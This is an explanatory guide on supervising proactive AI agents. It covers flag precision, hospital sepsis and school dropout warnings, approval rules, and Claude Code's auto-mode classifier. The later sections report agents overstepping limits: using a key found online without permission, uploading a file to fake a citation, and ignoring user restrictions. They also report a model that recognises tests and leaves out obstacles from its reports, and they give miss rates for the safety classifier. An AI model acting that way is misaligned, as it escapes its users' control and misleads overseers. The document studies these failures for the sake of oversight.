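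Staff can use the record of each run to find out why the agent left out the six emails. Suppose it never opened two of them, merged one with an older conversation, and ranked three too low to include. The two unopened emails had arrived on Saturday, so the practice corrects the dates in the instructions. It also tells the agent to compare client numbers before treating two messages as the same matter, which addresses the mistaken merge. The three low-ranked emails were all polite notes with official letters attached, so the practice has a program put any email with such an attachment at the top of the briefing, regardless of how the model ranks it. The practice then tests another week, and staff keep reading the mailbox themselves until a full comparison finds no omission that could have cost a client money.

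## Flagging cases at risk

The accounting practice also wants its agent to watch all 200 clients and flag those likely to miss a filing deadline, including clients who haven't written at all. An accountant used to go through the whole list every few weeks and might notice that a usually punctual client had sent nothing. If she now reads only the agent's flags, she no longer checks the other clients. The same can happen with patients, students or sales deals. OpenAI gives the example of a dot that tracks what a salesperson has promised each prospect, flags deals that have gone quiet and drafts the follow-ups.

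One way to find clients at risk is to calculate a statistical risk score from a fixed set of facts, such as the number of missing papers and past late filings, using weights learned from earlier cases. The same facts always produce the same score, and staff can choose the score at which to flag a client. But the score ignores any other information, such as an email saying that the café owner's bookkeeper has resigned. A language model can take that email into account, although its judgment may change with the wording of its instructions.

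An agent can score every client, have a language model read the correspondence in doubtful cases, and draft a reminder to each client it flags. The drafts save typing, but they also make it easier to act on a wrong flag. A reminder can read well even when the evidence behind it is weak, so the accountant needs to see the evidence beside the draft.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose 10 of the 200 clients will miss the next deadline unless somebody steps in (the practice's numbers are all invented). The agent catches 80% of them, which is 8 clients, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190, which is 19. The accountant gets 27 flags, 8 of them right, so the precision is about 30%. The 2 clients the agent missed are among the 173 it didn't flag.

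Precision is this low because punctual clients outnumber late ones by 19 to 1, so even a small share of the punctual clients is more people than a large share of the late ones. If b is the share of clients at risk (the base rate), s the share of those the agent catches, and f the share of the others it wrongly flags, precision is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). In the table, s stays at 80% and f at 10%, and only the base rate changes.

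| Clients at risk, per 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

When few clients are at risk, reducing wrong flags improves precision more than catching extra cases does. If the agent caught all 10 of the practice's late clients, precision would rise only to 34%. If it still caught 8 but wrongly flagged 5% of the other clients, precision would rise to about 46%.

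The practice can also raise the base rate by having the agent assess fewer, higher-risk clients. Suppose 40 clients still have papers missing two weeks before the deadline, and all 10 who will be late are among them. With the same error rates, the agent would flag 8 clients correctly and 3 wrongly, a precision of 73%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an agent that already uses missing papers in its predictions will have more trouble telling these 40 clients apart. Waiting until then also leaves staff less time to help.

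### Looking for missed clients

If the accountant herself checks 30 of the 173 unflagged clients, chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the 2 missed clients is 1 − (143 × 142)/(173 × 172), or 32%. She would have to check 51 for a 50% chance and 134 for a 95% chance, and checking 134 would save her less than a quarter of the work of checking everyone.

A single sample that turns up nothing proves little, as with the emails left out of the briefing, but repeating the check improves the chance of finding a missed client. If the agent misses 2 clients at every deadline and the accountant checks 30 unflagged clients each time, she has a 90% chance of finding at least one missed client over six deadlines. She can then look up why the agent missed that client and search for similar clients.

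After a deadline has passed, the practice can count the late clients the agent didn't flag. This is a better measure of how many the agent misses, but it comes too late to help those clients. A short random check before the deadline and a full count afterwards are both worth doing.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

For years, hospitals have used automated flags to look for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives. Studies have measured whether the flags are right, whether staff act on them, and whether patients do better. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

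Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, tested the model on 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. In only 183 of the stays with alerts, or about one in 38, did the patient have sepsis and not receive antibiotics in time.

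These results were much worse than Epic's own. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Results elsewhere also varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites discrimination scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

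Some of the model's apparent success came from the doctors' own suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The practice could overrate its agent in the same way if the agent flags clients whom the accountant has already chased twice, because those flags will often be right but she doesn't need them.

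Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. With the threshold at each system set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

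The four sites also show the effect of the base rate. The model wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis at Oregon Health & Science University and 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Yet precision was higher in Oregon, at 26% against 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The score needed to catch 60% of cases varied across the sites from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

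The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of cases there.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to start ignoring the true ones too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to both workload and the model's errors.

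Repeated alerts make the problem worse. The Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alert, they found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

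Suppose the practice's agent repeats its 27 flags every weekday for two weeks. The accountant would see 270 lines about 27 clients, only 8 of whom need help. If she tires of the list and follows up with half the clients, chosen roughly at random, she will reach about 4 of those 8. Staff would then reach only 40% of late clients, even though the agent catches 80% of them.

The practice therefore allows one flag per client per deadline, and the agent may repeat it only if something new has happened. The flags go into a separate weekly list, because 27 of them would not fit in a morning briefing limited to ten items.

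Hospitals have had more success with TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports results from 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases and raised 31,591 alerts. Staff entered evaluations for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those evaluated. At one hospital, staff feedback led the developers to make TREWS wait for a sign of organ failure before raising an alert. Waiting narrows the alerts to patients more likely to have sepsis, much as the practice can wait until papers are overdue.

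### Whether patients do better

In a 2022 study of TREWS, Roy Adams and colleagues examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. This is encouraging, but the study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded, so quick confirmation may not have caused the difference. For example, clinicians may respond faster on a quiet ward, where patients also get better care for other reasons.

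Evidence about outcomes is still limited. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured real-world results as well as accuracy. One of these was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This shows that alerts can speed up treatment, but not that they improve patients' outcomes.

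*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 analysis, combined 18 studies that recorded deaths. The risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (confidence interval 9% to 29%), but admissions to intensive care didn't clearly change. Hospitals may retrain staff or change their procedures when they introduce alerts, so the alerts may not account for the whole reduction in deaths. The 2026 study of Epic's new version didn't measure its effect on deaths, and better precision alone doesn't show that the new version reduced them.

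### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Starting in 2012, Wisconsin gave its schools a score from 0 to 100 for each student in the middle grades, estimating the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the score used attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results and demographic details. The system rated students as high risk if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise.

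Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the risk scores of about 215,000 students against whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. So the scores ranked students fairly well, even though most students labeled high-risk graduated on time.

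The low-risk group also included many students who needed help. About 11% of students were in the high-risk group, 6% in the moderate group and the rest in the low-risk group. By a rough calculation from these shares, more than a third of the students who didn't graduate on time were in the low-risk group, because it was so much larger than the others.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the thresholds, who were nearly identical apart from their label. Being labeled high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all.

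One likely difficulty is that schools receive flags without guidance on what to do next. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. Without such records, nobody can tell whether schools failed to act or acted in ways that didn't work. Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier trial that introduced a warning system in about half of 73 Midwestern schools, chosen at random. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with the system, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed.

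The researchers also question whether the state needed individual scores. Facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income, predicted dropout almost as well. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Choosing students by these facts alone would have found a group at least as suitable for help, at a lower cost.

The practice should make a similar comparison before relying on its agent. Suppose a simple spreadsheet rule that flags everyone who filed late last year finds 7 of the 10 clients at risk and wrongly flags 19 others. If the agent finds 8, the practice should count its benefit as one extra client, which may still be worth the effort.

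Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explained in a letter to school districts that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. The department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* reports that 92% of students graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10. Nobody knows what the rate would have been with the warnings, so this doesn't prove that they were useless.

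### Unequal errors

The Wisconsin scores also differed by race among students with the same risk. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, white students had a score of about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore offer help to white students before non-white students with the same risk. The scores for non-white students were more accurate, so greater accuracy for a group doesn't ensure fairer treatment when schools rank everyone on one list.

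A flag can also harm the person it is meant to help. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee, said that a high-risk label gives students no chance and that people who cared about her had made the difference. A school can reduce this harm by using the flag to offer help without showing the label to every teacher.

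A model's errors don't always differ between groups of patients. Wong and colleagues checked the new Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that followed each group's rate of sepsis.

At the practice, the agent will probably do better with clients who write emails than with clients who telephone or bring in papers, because the second group leaves little text for a language model to read. Suppose 160 clients write emails and 40 do not. The agent flags all 6 of the clients in the first group who will be late, but only 2 of the 4 in the second. It has then flagged 80% of late clients overall, but 100% in one group and 50% in the other. The accountant will see this difference only if she counts the groups separately, and with so few late clients she will need several deadlines to be sure of it.

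In Wisconsin, a blank score meant that the state had too little data about a student, not that the student was safe, and schools were supposed to investigate. The practice's agent should likewise keep a separate list of clients it has too little information about, so that staff can call them. When the accountant checks unflagged clients, she should also choose more of them from the 40 who rarely write.

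### Language models that flag cases

Published field tests of language models in this role still appear scarce, and two of the clearest come from health care. One added a language model to an existing risk score, and in the other, a language model reviewed clinicians' work.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis warning system at the University of California San Diego. A statistical model first gives each emergency patient a risk score between 0 and 1. The system raises an alert immediately if the score is above 0.75 and does nothing if it is below 0.5. For scores in between, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation then ranks the possible diagnoses. For these patients, the system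 raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

| Method, on 1,746 past visits | Share of sepsis cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical score alone | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| Language model reading notes alone | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Score, with notes read in doubtful cases | 72.1% | 52.9% |

The combination more than doubled precision and caught almost as many cases. It did about as well on 754 later visits in two working emergency departments, catching 70.8% of cases with 58.2% precision. The improvement came from using the language model only to find symptoms in text. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model now well out of date, so its poor results on its own are weak evidence about current models.

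About one in six patients in these tests had sepsis, a far higher share than at the hospitals that tested Epic's model, so the precision figures aren't directly comparable. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some false alarms may still have been useful. The study didn't measure whether patients recovered better.

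*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool runs unprompted and flags possible errors in a visit rather than patients at risk. When a clinician finishes part of the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red result. Clinicians can ignore a yellow warning, but they must open and acknowledge a red one before they continue. An earlier version waited for clinicians to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

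Much of the work went into choosing when to run the check and setting the thresholds for its alerts. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was reluctant to change them. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and another alert. The model also raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

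The study covered 39,849 visits, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. For diagnostic errors, that is about one fewer visit with an error in every 18. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

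During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red result fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned from the tool. Clinicians may also have learned which notes prevent a red result, and since the physicians judged the visits from written records, better notes could have raised their ratings even if care did not improve. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so an independent repeat of the study would be useful.

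COMPOSER-LLM alerts a nurse and AI Consult advises a clinician, but neither writes to the patient. Their results therefore don't show how well an agent like the practice's chooses whom to contact and drafts the message. The practice has to judge that from its own cases.

### Measuring flags after staff have acted on them

When staff help flagged clients, the flags can look less accurate than they were. Suppose 8 of 27 flagged clients would have filed late, but staff telephone all 27 and 6 of those 8 file on time. Four clients are then late, 2 with a flag and 2 without. Judging by the filing dates alone, someone would conclude that only 2 of the 27 flags were right, a precision of 7%, and that the agent caught half of the late clients. The true figures were 8 of 27 (30%) and 8 of 10 (80%). A developer who trained a new risk score on these dates would be labeling the 6 clients as punctual,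 so the score might not flag them next year.

In hospitals the distortion can go the other way, making a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually define sepsis as a suspected infection with signs of organ failure, and they identify suspected infections from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so more of the flagged patients will meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model came into use.

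The cleanest way to measure the agent is to run it for one deadline and save its flags where staff can't see them. Staff look after clients as usual. Their reminders will still prevent some late filings, but the flags can't influence whom they remind. The practice can then compare the flags with the filing dates and count the late clients that the agent flagged and staff didn't already know about.

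Once staff begin using the flags, the practice records the evidence for each flag before anyone calls the client, then records what the client said and what staff did. The flag was probably a false alarm if the client had the papers ready to send, and probably correct if the client had forgotten the deadline. If a client who had forgotten still filed late after the call, the agent flagged the right person, but the practice needs a better reminder.

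## Deciding which actions wait for approval

The accounting practice's agent has flagged 27 clients and drafted a reminder to each. The practice now has to decide whether the agent may send the reminders itself or must wait for an accountant's approval. It faces the same choice for every other action the agent has permission to take. Mistakes reach clients before anyone sees them if too few actions need approval, but staff start to click "approve" without reading when they get too many requests.

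### Sorting actions by the harm a mistake would do

OpenAI used an early version of this sorting for Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. According to its *Operator System Card* (2025), the company ranked actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Before adding safeguards, it ran the model on 100 typical requests, such as purchases and email chores, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, a wrongly dated medication reminder, a wrong food order, and two bulk removals of email labels.

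If an agent removes the label from one message, anyone can put it back, but after it has removed the labels from 3,000 messages, nobody may remember which label each one had. The approval rule for an action therefore needs to limit how many items the agent can change without asking.

The practice judges each kind of action on four points:

- whether staff could undo a mistake before it did harm
- whether the action affects anyone outside the office
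- how much the worst plausible mistake would cost
- whether a person could spot the mistake from what the agent shows when it asks for consent

An accountant can quickly spot a wrong recipient, but she can't tell from a finished tax return whether the agent left out a source of income.

Each action then gets one of four rules. The agent acts freely if staff can easily undo the action, it affects nobody outside the practice, and a mistake would do almost no harm. It acts and reports if staff can undo the action but might not notice a mistake themselves; somebody must then read the report while staff can still undo the action. It asks first if the action either affects outsiders or is hard to undo, and a person can judge it from the request. It never takes an action if the practice couldn't accept the worst possible mistake, or if nobody could judge the action in the time an approval normally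 takes.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake | Ease of checking | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label mail | Yes, unless there are many messages | Staff, slightly | A glance | Do freely, up to 50 messages a run |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Nobody until someone sends it | A minute or more | Do freely |
| Move newsletters to an archive folder | Yes | Staff, slightly | A glance at the list of senders | Do and report |
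| Send an email to a client | No | The client, and perhaps another client whose papers it contains | Quick for the recipient and attachments, slow for the facts | Ask first |
| Delete mail or client papers | Sometimes | The client and the practice | Hard, because someone must know whether another copy exists | Never |
| Pay a bill | Rarely | The practice | Quick for the amount, slow for whether the practice owes it | Never |
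| File a tax return | Only by correcting it with the tax authority | The client | Hours | Never |

A business that does different work might choose differently. For example, a shop that pays the same supplier every week could let an agent prepare the payment and ask the owner to approve it before sending it, because the owner would immediately recognise a wrong amount.

The permissions the practice has already set enforce the rules on sending, paying and filing. But Microsoft's permission for writing drafts also covers deleting messages, so the practice has to make sure its connector gives the agent no tool for deleting.

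A rough calculation helps with actions between the extremes. Let e be the chance that an action is wrong, L the time lost if a wrong one goes through, c the share of wrong ones that the approver catches, and t the time she spends on each request. Asking saves time if e × c × L is greater than t. Suppose 5% of letters are wrong, each wrong letter wastes an hour, and the accountant catches 80% of the wrong ones by reading each letter for a minute (all invented figures). Each request then saves 2.4 minutes on average, which is more than the minute she spends on it. If 5% of labels are wrong and each wrong label wastes a minute, a request saves less than three seconds, so the agent shouldn't ask. The result also depends heavily on the approver's attention. With letters, asking stops saving time if she catches fewer than a third of the wrong ones. An average like this shouldn't decide the rule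 where a mistake could be disastrous, such as sending out another client's tax return.

### How the products draw the line

Operator asked for confirmation before it completed a purchase or sent an email, and it refused to trade shares. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. On email sites, Operator's Watch Mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, kept Watch Mode for sending email and blocked bank transfers by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. Watch Mode doesn't suit a proactive agent, which does much of its work while its user is asleep or in a meeting and so has to hold its requests until somebody is free to answer them.

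Dots keep the confirmations, and purchases through ChatGPT Wallet also need a fingerprint or face check. OpenAI says it has strengthened the checks that help dots follow instructions such as drafting an email and waiting for approval to send it. Users can also add their own rules. Tom's Guide recommends specifying that a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits spending but doesn't authorise the dot to buy one. It also recommends that approval of a message cover only its exact wording and recipients, and not extend to the next message. Before a purchase, the dot should show the full cost, including tax, shipping and any recurring charge.

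Duet needs the user's approval to send, pay, sign or delete, and some actions are banned outright. Before sending a message or making a payment, it shows the user exactly what it plans to do. The Indian Express reports that it may not trade shares or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. The ban protects users who approve something while tired or after being deceived by a fraudster. It doesn't cover payroll, which Duet can still run. For actions outside these categories, an automatic classifier approves or refuses in the user's place.

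Muse also asks before it sends mail or buys anything. But one click on "allow always" lets it take that action without asking in every later case, as Matt Robb found when Muse gave out his address.

These promises depend on the agent recognising when it has to ask. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. The commentator thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, had a rate of 94% overall and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. Dots launched with a later model, so these rates are only a rough guide to their behaviour. At 94%, an agent would act without asking in 6 of every 100 cases that needed confirmation. The better result for payments and important messages is reassuring, but developers can only test the categories they have thought of.

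The rates also count only missing requests for approval, so an agent that asked before every action would score 100% but be unbearable to use. OpenAI addressed a fault that the rates don't measure when it made dots less likely to ask again for permission they already had.

### Why frequent prompts stop working

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In its standard manual mode, it asks before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

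A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured.

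Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the practice's accountant caught 13.6% of wrong letters, each minute she spent on approvals in the earlier example would save about 24 seconds.

The true rate for people at work could be higher, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code or clients of their own to lose. Anthropic was also about to replace manual approval, which gave it a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. But even if 13.6% is too low, the bias would have to be large for the true rate to provide good protection. The testers' lack of a personal stake is also a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because it didn't change between the first request and the fiftieth.

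Many users also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. A strict approval rule can therefore protect a person less than a moderate one if it annoys her so much that she turns it off.

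People seem to read approval requests more carefully when the requests are rare and offer a real choice. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, so this figure isn't comparable with the rate at which people catch dangerous actions.

### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

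To address approval fatigue, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a second AI model judges risky actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps on the same plans. Staff who are used to approving actions themselves may want to check which mode a new session starts in.

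Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check, because these actions change nothing or are easy to review and reverse. For other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks the same evidence again with more careful reasoning. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to consult the user.

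The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive text from files or web pages either, which blocks most prompt injection. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A programmer who says "Clean up my branches", for instance, hasn't authorised the agent to delete a large batch of saved versions.

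On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. The full process, which adds a more careful second look, wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second look also let more dangerous actions through. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous (an invented figure). At the published rates, the full process would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so one block in six would be right. A wrong block here usually just means the agent has to try once more, but this many wrong blocks would be intolerable if each one interrupted a person.

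The share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses varies greatly between tests, and the table includes results from different versions of the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks and tested it again after Anthropic had improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test on ambiguous requests related to running software systems.

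| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| The clearly dangerous commands that the testers saw | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its authority | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17% figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. These misses and the 81% figure both show that the classifier is good at spotting obviously dangerous actions but much worse at judging what a vague instruction permits.

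The comparison with human approval is therefore strongest for obvious dangers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the testers' study, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

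The classifier has another weakness with proactive agents, because it infers what the user wants from what the user has written, and nobody has requested the particular work the agent starts. The only evidence of consent may be a standing instruction from months ago, such as "keep clients on schedule", which could cover a reminder, a phone booking or a complaint to a client's bank. This is another reason to replace general instructions with specific jobs, here drafting reminders to clients with papers missing. The classifier and staff can then compare the agent's actions with a definite job.

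A classifier trained on dangerous commands is also the wrong check for many office mistakes. For instance, the letter asking the café owner for a statement she has already delivered contains no dangerous action.

### How supervision changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) reprints an Anthropic study of how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the study.

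These changes are consistent with each other, because a user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but has to interrupt once approvals are switched off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, noting that they don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but was still low.

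It is unclear whether the new habits are safer. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned to recognise problems, or because they give the agent harder tasks and it runs into problems more often. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Anthropic notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they had never liked. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, nonetheless takes the study as evidence against the simple claim that nobody reviews anything.

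Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unattended work (the top 0.1%) also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Most programmers were still sitting beside the agent and could stop it at any moment. An accountant whose agent works overnight can't rely on interrupting it instead of approving its actions, so she has to keep more of the approvals or restrict what the agent can do while she is away.

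### Scope violations

An approval rule works only if the agent follows it. Scope violations, actions the user did not authorise, often come from eagerness. Anthropic distinguishes between overeager agents, which understand the goal but take more initiative than the user would approve, and agents that make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. In one internal case, a user told Claude to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. An agent at the practice could similarly confuse two clients called Martin.

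In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, most of them from development and testing. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes two that fit the definition exactly. A system answering a routine question used, without permission, a programming key it had found online. Another solved its problem correctly, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could meet a request to cite a web source. Both systems were still trying to complete their assigned tasks. A user who looked only at the second system's answer would have seen nothing wrong.

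Developers now test whether models obey limits, separately from testing their ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for two smaller models, lists tests of whether the models obey restrictions and respect automatic review and warnings. Newer models don't always do better on such tests. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi reviewed OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the model was substantially better than its predecessor but had an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions".

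The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it fell short on staying within scope and authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman played down the shortfall, and CBS News quotes him as saying that the model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals". A small decline can still matter in a product used at large scale. Suppose users give an agent 10 million tasks a day, and the share with a serious scope violation rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 (invented figures). Violations would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, though the average user would never notice.

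OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as thezvi quotes it, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work, but showed more signs of recognising tests. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how carefully it behaves in an office. The model also left out known obstacles more often, which is a particular problem for "do and report" because that rule relies on the agent's account of what happened. The practice's program should write the report from its own log of actions.

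Users can also widen an agent's scope without meaning to. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes a principle on controlling and communicating side effects. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a revision lets users override this principle, which nobody could do before. The change probably makes little practical difference, but it is a reason to avoid instructions such as "do whatever it takes to get the papers in".

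### Whether a person should approve more or less

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as they hand more control to a system, because nobody can correct the decisions it makes alone. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way. Bomber crews ran to their planes before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, but they favour partly autonomous systems that leave people some control.

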